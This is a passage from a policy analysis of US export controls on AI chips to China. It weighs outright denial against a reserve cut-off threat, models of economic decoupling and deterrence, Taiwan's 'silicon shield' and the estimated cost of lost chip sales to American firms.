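Denial does need persistence, and Washington has shown little. It reversed its restriction on the H20 within three months. Bresnick thinks Beijing's limits on rare earth exports scared the administration into a softer policy. Enforcement has also been weak. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. China counts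 goods by where they were made, so its figure includes servers that arrive through countries such as Malaysia. Some of these are ordinary, unrestricted servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit suggest that many contain AI chips.

### What denial gives up

A state that has already stopped selling chips could still offer to resume sales in return for a concession, but people who consider the chips too dangerous to sell would think few concessions justified doing so. None of American Compass's five recommendations sets terms for resuming sales.

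Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States and China to agree to slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. He argues that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade. Washington can make that threat only while some trade continues.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants both denial and an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a plan to coordinate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". His first essay, in September, had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called that essay further proof that the United States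 was seeking technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted that China's cooperation was needed while proposing to hold China back. Another Chinese researcher pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese AI models.

Beijing would probably complain about export controls whatever their merits, but Xiang identifies a real difficulty. If Washington will not trade chips for cooperation, Beijing needs another reason to cooperate, such as its own fear of losing control of advanced AI. That may be enough, but Washington would have less influence over the terms.

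### Keep the controls few and narrow

Opponents of broad export controls think the controls weaken the companies that give the United States its lead. In *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (May 2025), ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, accepted that American firms should not supply the Chinese military, but called exclusion from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". It argued that sales in the United States alone could not pay the high cost of developing each new generation of chips. Nvidia had just reported a $5.5 billion loss from the H20 restrictions. The argument is weaker while AI chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell elsewhere much of what it would have sold to China, but it would become stronger again if demand fell.

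Scarcity also creates customers for Chinese chipmakers. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 processor in Taiwan in 2019. After American restrictions ended that arrangement, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a slightly better version there. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) acknowledges that Huawei was already investing in AI, but predicts that it would invest more if American policy left Chinese buyers short of chips.

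ITIF's figures for China's national chip funds give each side some support. Beijing put 139 billion yuan into the first fund in 2014, 204 billion into the second in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) into the third in 2024. As supporters of denial say, the first fund came well before the October 2022 controls. The second was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. That faster growth fits the view that American pressure speeds up Chinese investment, but it also fits a programme that was going to grow anyway. The figures cover only part of Brookings' concern, which is that Huawei gains buyers as well as subsidies.

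Brookings is at least as concerned about markets outside China. Huawei sells phones and other connected devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Future AI services will probably run partly on such devices and partly in data centres, so a country full of Huawei devices has some reason to buy Huawei's data-centre chips too. American chips can still win those sales while they are clearly better. If controls push Huawei to catch up, American firms could lose customers that Washington never tried to restrict. Brookings would therefore let American firms sell China highly capable chips, though not the best ones.

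That policy looks much like selling chips while keeping a cut-off in reserve, since the same products would be exported. But someone who wants leverage needs China to stay dependent and to know that supply could stop, while someone who wants narrow controls hopes Chinese companies will see little danger in buying American chips. If talk of addiction and off switches helped bring about Beijing's ban on the H20, as Saari argued, then advertising the threat loses some of the sales the threat depends on.

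Other countries watch how Washington treats its customers. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on the number of advanced chips that 120 countries could buy, including Israel, India and Singapore. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May. It later relaxed limits on chips for China while members of Congress tried to tighten them. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that these reversals make it hard for allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. It advises America's partners to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, and links this worry to the growth of "sovereign AI", national projects to build AI under domestic control. The evidence that buyers are leaving American suppliers is weaker, since a country can build its own data centre and still fill it with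 Nvidia chips.

Chatham House also doubts that chips will remain a chokepoint, because smugglers get around the controls and developers learn to do more with less hardware. It cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model surprised American investors in January 2025. Supporters of denial draw the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. Bresnick notes that it trained the model on Nvidia chips, and American Compass says the company's market share later collapsed when it ran short of H20s. These accounts are compatible, because a company can train a good model with limited hardware and then lack the chips to serve millions of users.

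Chatham House wants governments to add limits on the computing available for training powerful systems, restrictions on who can use AI models and at what scale, and identity checks on customers who use advanced systems through the cloud. Its argument counts against relying on chip controls, but gives less support to ITIF's wish for fewer restrictions.

### Why both camps expect the threat to wear out

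The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests, since both support controls on the most advanced chipmaking machines. ITIF would keep the existing controls, because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," and American Compass wants tighter ones. They disagree mainly about finished chips.

They also agree that nobody can hold a cut-off in reserve for ever. Bresnick expects China to use American chips while it builds replacements, and Chatham House expects rivals to get around any single point of control. Supporters of denial conclude that Washington should use its advantage before it disappears, while those who favour narrow controls think it should not frighten away customers to protect leverage it is losing anyway.

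Defenders of the reserve threat can answer that it need not last forever. If they mainly want to deter an attack on Taiwan in the next five years, five years of dependence would be enough. The main disagreements are partly factual: whether China will stay dependent that long, how much a cut-off would hurt the United States, and how much a lead in computing is worth.

Forecasts of Chinese production have been unreliable so far. In May 2025, ITIF reported that analysts expected Huawei's 910C to match Nvidia's H100 at 60% to 70% of the cost. Later that year, American Compass cited a forecast that memory shortages would limit Huawei to 250,000 to 300,000 of those chips in 2026. Bresnick reports that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The two production forecasts are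 for different chips, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that Huawei has escaped the worst of the predicted shortage while remaining far behind its competitors.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates how two American policies would change the gap in computing power. Under the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent computing through large American cloud providers. Under the second, it blocks unauthorised rentals and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The table gives American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese firms could use.

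| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese output, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in every column. But if Brookings is right that scarcity speeds up Chinese chipmaking, the fair comparison is between managed access with slow Chinese growth and strict enforcement with fast growth. Both end at 5 to 1 in 2030, so strict enforcement would give the United States a larger lead in 2027, but that advantage would be gone three years later. Analysts quoted by the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, expect both effects. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reports their view that tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing,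 while demand for cheap AI services could speed the shift to Chinese chips.

### What a lead in computing buys

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the overall American advantage in AI computing power at about 9 to 1. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in hardware because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

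Those two numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of computing. In Rhodium Group's figures for 2027, moving from managed access to strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 42% less computing, if the American total stayed the same. Their research would then run at about 76% of its former speed, so a year's work would take nearly 16 months. This calculation is rough because it applies an estimate for individual labs to a whole country, but it gives an idea of the delay that denial might cause.

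Each running copy of a model needs its own share of computing power, so 42% less hardware means about 42% fewer AI workers in offices, factories and the armed forces. Parrack considers a lead in the number of AI workers more dependable than a research lead of a few months, which China could erase by stealing a model or the methods behind it.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military dominance. Manufacturing, energy, minerals, engineers and alliances also determine what a country can do, and China is strong in several of them. Some military uses of AI need little advanced hardware. Bresnick, who favours denial, says that image-recognition systems often run without the best chips, and he describes export controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time to prepare.

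### Why the value of delay depends on timing

Four months matter a great deal if one country gains a lasting advantage in that time, and much less if AI spreads through the economy over decades. Rhodium Group treats this as the basic question behind the dispute over controls. The answer depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States has only a short time to use its lead in computing before this process speeds up. Nvidia's Jensen Huang plays it down as another step in the normal development of AI.

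Whether denial is the better policy depends partly on when decisive AI arrives. Suppose denial is worth 10 to the issuing state if decisive AI arrives while China is still short of chips. If it arrives later, denial leaves the state worse off by 4, through lost sales and a stronger Chinese industry. Denial is then the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above 4 in 14, or about 29%. Two people who accept these values could still disagree about the policy because one puts that chance at 10% and the other at 50%.

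The forecasts by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* are well above the line. They all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. From this they infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their forecast has changed a lot in a short time and could change again. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

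Short timelines strengthen the case for denial only up to a point. If decisive AI arrived within a few months, a ban on new chips would come too late to matter much, because in the earlier example the rival was only a third short after a full year. Denial is most valuable if the decisive period comes after the shortage has had time to build up but before Chinese factories can make up for it.

Supporters of denial would also use the time for safety. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The United States can more easily slow down if China is also moving slowly. But Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A government that needs China to sign within a year may regret having given up its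 bargaining power.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. A hospital may have to change its procedures, and a regulator its rules, before either can make much use of a better model. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

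The argument that organisations will adopt AI slowly includes no position on chip exports, but it makes a few months' lead in research less valuable. If armies and companies need ten years to reorganise around AI, a country that gets the next model four months late loses little, while the country that refused to sell it chips could be losing customers for the whole ten years. A large shortage of computing would still hurt the rival once its organisations were ready to use AI widely, but by then China would have had years to build the factories that denial was meant to leave it without.

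## The case for reducing one's own exposure first, so that the threat is believed

A rival may doubt a threat to cut off its AI hardware if carrying it out would do too much harm to the state making the threat. That state can reduce the harm before a crisis by finding other suppliers for the goods it buys from the rival, stockpiling those goods, and perhaps selling the rival less. It would pay higher prices and lose some sales in peacetime so that the rival takes the threat seriously later.

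### Why a state might separate from a rival in advance

Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu, two economists in France, made this argument formally about war in a February 2026 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*, a summary from Vranceanu's business school, ESSEC, describes two superpowers with closely linked economies and a territory they might fight over. The defender first decides how far to separate its economy from the attacker's. The attacker then decides whether to attack. If it does, the defender either resists, at a heavy economic cost to both, or accepts a bad compromise, such as dividing the territory.

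The attacker first predicts how the defender would respond to an attack. A defender that depends heavily on trade with the attacker would rather give up land than lose the trade, so the attacker expects it to yield and attacks. The defender can insist beforehand that it would fight, but once attacked, it would be better off yielding. If it has already given up much of the trade, it has less to lose by resisting, and the attacker may hold back. Besancenot and Vranceanu compare this to a company that makes a costly investment it cannot recover in order to keep a competitor out of its market.

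A hypothetical example shows why the defender needs the right amount of trade with the attacker. Suppose the defender loses 30 if it accepts the compromise. If it fights, it expects to lose 15 in territory and military costs, plus all its trade with the attacker, so it will fight only if that trade is worth less than 15. The attacker gains 25 if the defender accepts the compromise. If the defender fights, the attacker expects to gain 10 but loses as much trade as the defender does. Each unit of trade the defender gives up in advance leaves it half a unit worse off.

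| Trade at stake at the start | What the defender does beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nothing, because it would already fight | The attacker attacks, risking 5 in trade to gain 10 |
| 50 | Cuts trade to just under 15, at a cost of about 18 | The attacker holds back |
| 90 | Nothing, because separating would cost about 38 | The attacker attacks and the defender gives way |

With 90 units of trade, the defender would lose more by separating than the 30 it would lose in the compromise. With only 5, the attacker has so little trade to lose that it attacks even though it expects a fight. Deterrence works between these extremes, as it does in Besancenot and Vranceanu's model when both sides know each other's interests. The defender does best to separate just enough to make its resistance believable.

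The attacker may not know how much the defender cares about the territory. Suppose a less committed defender would lose only 20 in the compromise. With just under 15 units of trade left, it would lose nearly 30 by fighting, so it would still give way. But it might separate to look determined, because it would lose 18 by separating, which is less than 20. An attacker that sees a defender separate therefore can't be sure which kind it faces. The attacker would gain 25 if the defender yields and lose about 5 if it fights, so it expects to gain from attacking if the chance of facing the less committed kind is above one in six. If its estimate of that chance rose from 15% to 20%, it would attack.

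The committed defender could try to cut its trade so far that an uncommitted one would not copy it. In the example, this would mean giving up more than 40 units of trade, at a cost of more than 20. That would leave less than 10, and the attacker would then risk less than 10 in trade to gain 10, so it would attack anyway. Besancenot and Vranceanu likewise find that when resolve is hidden, several outcomes are possible, some peaceful and some risky, and a small change in beliefs can switch between them.

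People also find it hard to judge how much trade to cut. *The Strategic Rationale for Economic Decoupling* (Vranceanu, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which many players in the defender's role either kept all their trade or made extreme cuts. Both choices encouraged the other player to attack.

### What carries over to a cut-off

In the war model, the army punishes the attacker and lost trade only weakens the defender's will to fight, whereas in a cut-off the lost trade is itself the punishment. If the United States prepared by selling China fewer chips, both countries would have less to lose from a cut-off. This makes preparation a problem, because the threat must hurt China as well as be worth carrying out.

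The argument applies much better to what the issuing state buys. Buying rare earths from other countries would make the United States less vulnerable to Chinese retaliation without making China less dependent on American chip technology. In the earlier example, a cut-off under heavy trade would make the rival lose 100, but the issuing state would lose 40 and gain only 30 by carrying it out. Suppose half of that 40 came from retaliation. If stockpiles and new suppliers reduced the loss from retaliation from 20 to 5, the issuing state's total loss would fall to 25. That is less than its gain of 30, so the threat would become credible, and the rival would still lose 100.

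These preparations take years, and the rival can watch them happen. If the rival sees its hold on rare earths slipping, it has a reason to use that hold soon. It can also reduce its own dependence on foreign AI hardware in the meantime, so the state making the threat gains credibility only if it fixes its weaknesses faster than the rival does.

### Fishman's test for a chokepoint

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, builds low self-harm into the definition of a chokepoint. Fishman, who directs a centre on economic power at the Council on Foreign Relations, sets three conditions:

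- One country, or a group of close allies, holds a dominant share of the market, typically close to 90%.
- Buyers cannot find substitutes in the short term.
- The country in control can do serious damage to the target while suffering little itself.

The American consumer market fails the first condition because the United States accounts for only about 13% of world imports. China's exports reached a record in 2025 despite American tariffs. Medical masks failed the second condition. In early 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year. Tariffs on Canada fail the third condition. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United States and cannot easily redirect them, but one economist estimated that a 25% tariff would cost American households about $700 each. Washington exempted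 most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff it actually charged was 3.1%.

Chinese rare earths pass all three. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting them and the magnets made from them in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of the US supply of a single element, neodymium, would reduce US output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the United States would lose about 18 times as much as China earned from all these exports.

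Fishman also counts advanced chip technology among America's strongest chokepoints. Chips probably pass the third condition for now, because Nvidia has stopped shipping to China and has few sales there left to lose. It is less clear that chipmaking machines pass, because ASML still relies on sales to China. But counting only lost sales can understate the self-harm, which also includes the harm from any retaliation, and Beijing could retaliate with rare earths. After China restricted rare earths in April 2025, Ford briefly closed a factory for lack of magnets, and Washington agreed to reduce its tariffs.

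Fishman recommends that the United States build just enough supply outside China to break the monopoly, with capacity that can expand quickly in a crisis, which would not require replacing all its Chinese imports. He supports a proposed trade zone in which the United States, the European Union, Japan and others would set minimum prices for critical minerals, finance mines and processing plants together, and buy from one another. A new rare earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has predicted that the United States could break China's monopoly within two years.

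To deter an attack on Taiwan, Fishman favours selling AI chips to China now and keeping the cut-off in reserve. Together with his advice on minerals, this means reducing American dependence on China while increasing China's dependence on the United States. Beijing can see both aims, and it has already limited imports of American chips.

Fishman thinks Washington's greatest weakness in economic conflicts is its low tolerance for pain. In its second term, the Trump administration has repeatedly backed away from tariffs when markets fell. New suppliers would reduce the pain, but the president would still have to convince the public that the rest was worth bearing.

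### How separation can make war more likely

Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig (2025) argue in *The Fragmentation Paradox* that a state can also make war more likely by reducing what it would lose in one. Their model centres on the opportunity cost of war, which is roughly the percentage of its consumption that a country would lose if a dispute became a war. Formally, it is the logarithm of consumption in peace minus the logarithm of consumption in war.

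In the model, each leader knows privately how bad a war would be for their own country, and each announces a figure for this. The country that announces the higher figure concedes half the difference, so both leaders have a reason to announce a low one to get a better deal. If the two figures together imply that the countries would gain from fighting, no concession can satisfy both sides, so the talks fail and war begins.

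Let A and B be the two countries' opportunity costs of war, and let h measure how much the leaders hide from each other. The chance that a dispute ends peacefully is

((A + B) / h)²,

up to a maximum of 1. On average, the first country concedes (A − B)/2 to keep the peace. If it reduces A by trading less, it concedes less, and a war would do it less harm. But A + B also falls, so war becomes more likely.

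Mayer and colleagues estimated the opportunity cost of war using trade data for 1995 to 2020 that show how industries in different countries supply one another. They simulated a conventional war that reduced output by 13%, an estimate based on past wars, and made trade more expensive. America's opportunity cost of war with China peaked in 2014 at 14.4% of consumption. Most of this came from the direct damage of war, and only about 1.3 percentage points from lost trade.

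They then simulated a 25% increase in the cost of bringing Chinese goods into the United States. Imports from China fell from $556 billion to $192 billion, and the chance of settling a dispute peacefully fell by about three percentage points. The formula shows how a small change in the cost of war can have this effect. Suppose A and B are both 14.4 and h equals their total, 28.8, so peace is certain. If separation reduces the total to 28.4, the chance of peace falls to 97.2%.

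That result depends heavily on h, which nobody can measure. Mayer and colleagues set h so that peace was only just certain in 2018, so any fall in the cost of war from that point adds risk. If h were 28, peace would remain certain after the same separation. They acknowledge that their starting point is a limiting case, and they also try less peaceful ones.

When peace is only just certain, the best increase in the cost of Chinese imports is 8%, compared with 13% if the United States ignored the risk of war. Reducing the damage a war would do becomes more worthwhile as the initial risk of war rises. If a dispute had only a 70% chance of ending peacefully, modest separation would start to give the United States a security benefit. The best increase returns to 13% only when that chance falls below 60%.

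The same economists applied a version of the model to Ukraine, which halved its imports from Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) estimate in *Can sanctions deter wars?* that cutting imports reduced Ukraine's wartime losses by nearly two percentage points of consumption but raised the probability of war by more than five percentage points. The second figure depends on their assumption that there was no risk of war in 1995, and it leaves most of the reasons for the 2022 invasion unexplained.

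The two theories agree that separation makes a state more willing to fight. In Besancenot and Vranceanu's basic model, the attacker can see this and backs down. In the other theory, each side is unsure how much the other could bear, and a tougher position can make the talks fail. Which theory fits better depends largely on how well Beijing can judge American resolve, and Washington's reversals on tariffs and chip exports make that resolve hard to judge.

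Evidence on trade in general is also mixed. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, doubling trade between two countries makes military conflict between them about 30% less likely. But countries that expect to fight may trade less for that reason, which would make trade appear to prevent more conflict than it does. Grinberg (2026), in *The paradox of wartime commerce*, disputes the common assumption that trade stops when a war starts. If enemies keep trading, they lose less trade in a war than that assumption implies, so reducing their dependence on each other beforehand protects them from a smaller loss.

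The fragmentation paradox applies less directly to a cut-off than to tariffs. AI hardware is a small part of trade between the United States and China, and in these calculations all lost trade accounts for less than a tenth of America's cost of war. Unlike a tariff, a conditional threat leaves trade in place during peace and adds to the rival's losses if war begins, so it raises B. If the United States also found other sources of rare earths, A would fall, but the total could still rise. Mayer and colleagues make a similar argument about sanctions on Russia, which in their simulation could have deterred the 2022 invasion if Western governments had credibly announced them a year earlier.

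### Committing to a costly threat

A state can also make its threat believable by making it harder for itself to back down. Congress could pass a law requiring a cut-off if China attacked Taiwan. In the heavy-trade example, if breaking the law would do the president harm equivalent to 15, the gain from carrying out the threat would rise from 30 to 45. The law would not change the loss of 40, so the gain would now be larger than the loss.

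The law would have to define an attack. China could begin with a partial blockade or seize a small outlying island, and someone in Washington would have to decide whether that counted. A president who could make that decision alone, or waive the cut-off, would have nearly as much freedom as before. Congress can also weaken the law later. A 1994 American law required sanctions against countries that newly tested nuclear weapons. India tested in May 1998 anyway, and Pakistan followed within weeks. The United States imposed the sanctions, but by July, when American wheat farmers were about to lose sales to Pakistan, Congress had exempted credit for farm exports. By October it had let the president waive many of the remaining sanctions for a year.

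Fishman also wants Congress to put more sectors off limits to economic weapons unless it approves their use, and to limit the president's power to impose sanctions on treaty allies. These limits could be combined with an automatic cut-off. A law that required a cut-off after an invasion but prohibited one in a tariff dispute would make both the threat and the self-restraint described by Clayton and colleagues more believable.

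An agreement with allies could specify in advance which goods each country would stop selling, what event would trigger the cut-off, and who would compensate the companies that lost the most. A government that backed out would break a promise to its allies as well as to its rival. Fishman says American financial power is usually strong enough for sanctions to work without allies, and that the main reason to include them is to stop customers moving to their currencies. After the large Western economies and Japan froze Russia's reserves together in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose while the shares of the euro, pound and yen fell. Allies matter more in chipmaking, because Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that American companies do not. But each new member could also delay the cut-off, and China could offer the most exposed one a reason to do so.

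A third approach is to begin with a small step and threaten larger ones. Dividing a cut-off into ten equal parts achieves nothing by itself, since the issuing state would lose 4 and gain 3 from each part. The state has to start with the measures that hurt the rival most relative to the harm they do to the state itself. Suppose that if the state closed rented computing accounts and stopped machine repairs, the rival would lose 40, while the state would lose 8 and gain 12. The rival should believe that part of the threat. But it would lose 60 by giving in to the original demand, so it would rather accept the loss of 40, and the smaller threat could win only a smaller concession.

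Fishman advises against tightening restrictions gradually, because the target starts adapting as soon as the first one takes effect. That objection is strongest for goods the rival can stockpile, such as memory chips and chipmaking machines, and weakest for rented computing and future repairs, which it cannot store. A state that wanted to escalate gradually would therefore do better to stop deliveries of goods first and services later, even where stopping services would harm it less.

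Another proposal is to prepare a slower break. WWSG's *The Case for Avalanche Decoupling From China* argues that Washington must show Xi Jinping a credible plan for full economic separation over time, one that would do lasting damage to China without harming America's interests. Spreading the break over several years would give American companies time to adjust, but Chinese companies could use that time too.

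### Taiwan's threat to destroy its own chip plants

The most extreme proposal of this kind is *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal. McKinney and Harris doubted that the United States could still stop an invasion of Taiwan by force. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to win within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. They therefore proposed that Taiwan deter China by threatening to destroy TSMC's plants, so that the island would be "positively costly to maintain" even if China conquered it. They combined this threat with efforts to reassure Beijing and make the present situation easier for it to accept.

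Elbridge Colby, whom Trump later nominated as under secretary of defence for policy, supported the idea, writing in 2023 that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched" (Data Center Dynamics, *Trump’s Undersecretary of Defense for Policy repeatedly said TSMC fabs should be*).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* raises several objections. China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, and if it invades, it will already have accepted the economic costs. The plants depend on foreign support, as Pottinger pointed out, so Washington could stop them simply by withholding American tools and services. Talk of destroying them also gives China useful propaganda and may make Taiwanese people less willing to resist. In Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025), for example, a Chinese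 government spokesman cites Colby's remarks as evidence that the United States disregards Taiwan's interests.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles. It instead recommends a chip embargo on China, which would deny it the technology without destroying Taiwan's industry.

McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, answers that the plants can affect China's decision to invade even if they are not its main reason for doing so. Beijing weighs all the costs and benefits, and at least one prominent Chinese economist has called for seizing TSMC. He also doubts that China would remain unable to run the plants, because its engineers have already achieved more with older lithography machines than many people expected. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official,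 warned that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that her objection implies the United States would buy advanced chips from occupied Taiwan.

His reply to Flournoy also bears on whether the threat is credible. By the time Taiwan had to carry out the threat, it might already have lost the plants to China, so its government would lose much less by destroying them than it would in peacetime. But Taiwan would have to act while it still controlled the plants, probably before it knew whether it would lose the war. If it then held out, it would have destroyed its most valuable industry for nothing. Even if it were defeated, the plants' workers would still need jobs.

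Shutting the machines down remotely might avoid part of this problem. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML can remotely disable its extreme ultraviolet machines. McKinney thinks involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. If engineers could later restart the machines, Taiwan would also risk less by using the switch early, but China might hope to restart them too. The shutdown signal might not arrive, because China could cut the fifteen fibre-optic cables that connect Taiwan to the internet before it invades. McKinney considers Taiwan's satellite backup too easy to jam.

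### What chip controls do to Taiwan's "silicon shield"

The "silicon shield" is the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. The original argument was that the United States would defend Taiwan's chips as it had defended Kuwait's oil. Later, China came to depend on Taiwanese chips too, so it had its own reason to avoid a war that would stop production.

American export controls weaken that second reason. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that as China loses access to Taiwan's best chips, it has less to lose from a war that stops their production. The United States still depends on those chips for its lead in AI. Suppose that before the controls, stopping production would have set American AI back by 60 units and Chinese AI by 40, improving China's relative position by 20. If the controls reduce China's loss to 10,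 the same war improves its position by 50. Chinese leaders who feared that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage in AI might then see an attack as a way to prevent it.

McKinney similarly concludes that the more chips China loses in peacetime, the smaller the shock when a war takes away the rest. If China failed to develop substitutes, it would also have more reason to seize Taiwan's plants. People who want to deter an invasion therefore have a serious objection to denial, though it applies to only part of what China would lose. Taiwanese companies produce 68% of the world's chips, including many phone and car chips that the AI controls don't restrict. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also stress that politics will remain Beijing's main reason for any decision about Taiwan, and that Chinese leaders may not think decisive AI is close.

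Washington is also trying to reduce its own dependence on Taiwan. Trump administration officials have demanded that 40% of chipmaking move to the United States by 2028, according to the Stimson Center. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, but in 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent before 2030, partly because those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. China could do more damage to American AI by attacking before the United States becomes independent than after. Once it does, a war over Taiwan would harm the United States less, so Washington could more easily cut off China's remaining supplies but would have less reason to defend the island.

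## What a total cut-off would cost the issuing state

How much the issuing state should spend on reducing its exposure depends on what a cut-off would cost it. For the United States, the first cost would be lost sales. With less revenue, chipmakers might spend less on research and employ fewer people, and their shares would probably fall. China could retaliate. Customers in other countries might also move to suppliers that Washington has less power over.

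No study covers all of this. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (November 2025) models lost sales and uses them to estimate the effects on research and jobs. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures share prices, revenue, staff numbers and bank loans at American companies after earlier controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compares research spending and patents. Two papers examine retaliation with rare earths: *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026) and *Global implications of export controls on rare earths* (Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues). None of these studies estimates how many customers outside China would leave.

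### The sales that chipmakers would lose

ITIF's model starts from 2024, when American firms sold $318 billion of chips, about half of the world market. China bought $151 billion of chips that year, just over half of them ($77 billion) from American firms. In the model's main scenario, full separation, American firms lose all $77 billion in sales. In milder scenarios they lose 50%, 25% or 10%. The 10% scenario represents a ban on sales to listed Chinese companies only.

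American chipmakers spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024. If that share stays the same, losing $77 billion in revenue would cut research spending by about $14 billion, from $56 billion to $43 billion. In the model, jobs also fall in proportion to revenue, so the industry would lose over 80,000 of its roughly 345,000 jobs. By an industry estimate, each chip job supports another 5.7 jobs in the wider economy, so almost 500,000 more jobs would be lost there.

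ITIF assumes, without testing it, that research spending and employment fall in proportion to revenue. China provides 24% of American chip revenue, so losing it would cut both by 24%. A company that lost that much revenue might instead protect its research by cutting dividends or borrowing, because its next product depends on that research. ITIF expects the opposite, that firms would devote a smaller share of their revenue to research, and so regards its constant share as cautious. The job figures also count everyone who loses a job, without subtracting those who find another.

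The $77 billion covers every kind of chip, including sensors and car chips, which is far more than AI hardware. But it leaves out chipmaking machines, design software and rented computing, which a cut-off would include. The model also uses the same American share of the Chinese market for every type of chip, though ITIF acknowledges that the real shares vary. Using one share implies $20 billion of memory sales, which looks too high, because Micron is the only large American memory maker and in 2023 Beijing barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products.

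In the model, foreign competitors take over the sales that American firms lose. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan gain a combined $62 billion, and Chinese companies gain $9 billion. These gains depend on Washington not using the foreign direct product rule. In a real cut-off Washington would use it, and TSMC and Samsung would lose Chinese customers instead of gaining them. American firms would then have less to fear from stronger competitors, but allied governments would have much more reason to object.

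By the tenth year the annual loss would reach $91 billion, but American chipmakers would still grow. They would earn $313 billion five years after full separation, almost exactly what they earned in 2024, and $429 billion after ten years. They would spend $57 billion on research in the fifth year, slightly more than in 2024. The industry would survive but lose about five years of growth, which is serious when competitors keep investing.

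ITIF argues that Washington should keep chip export controls to a minimum. Its model leaves out any security benefit from the controls, as well as Chinese retaliation, which would add to the cost, and sales to other buyers, which would reduce it. The model's central figure is in line with an earlier Boston Consulting Group projection of about $83 billion in 2018 dollars, cited in Steinfeld's 2025 law journal article, *Chips, China and Choke Points*. The article also cites a projection of $1 trillion, which would be about 13 years of the sales in ITIF's model, so the two projections can hardly measure the same thing.

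### What happened to suppliers after earlier controls

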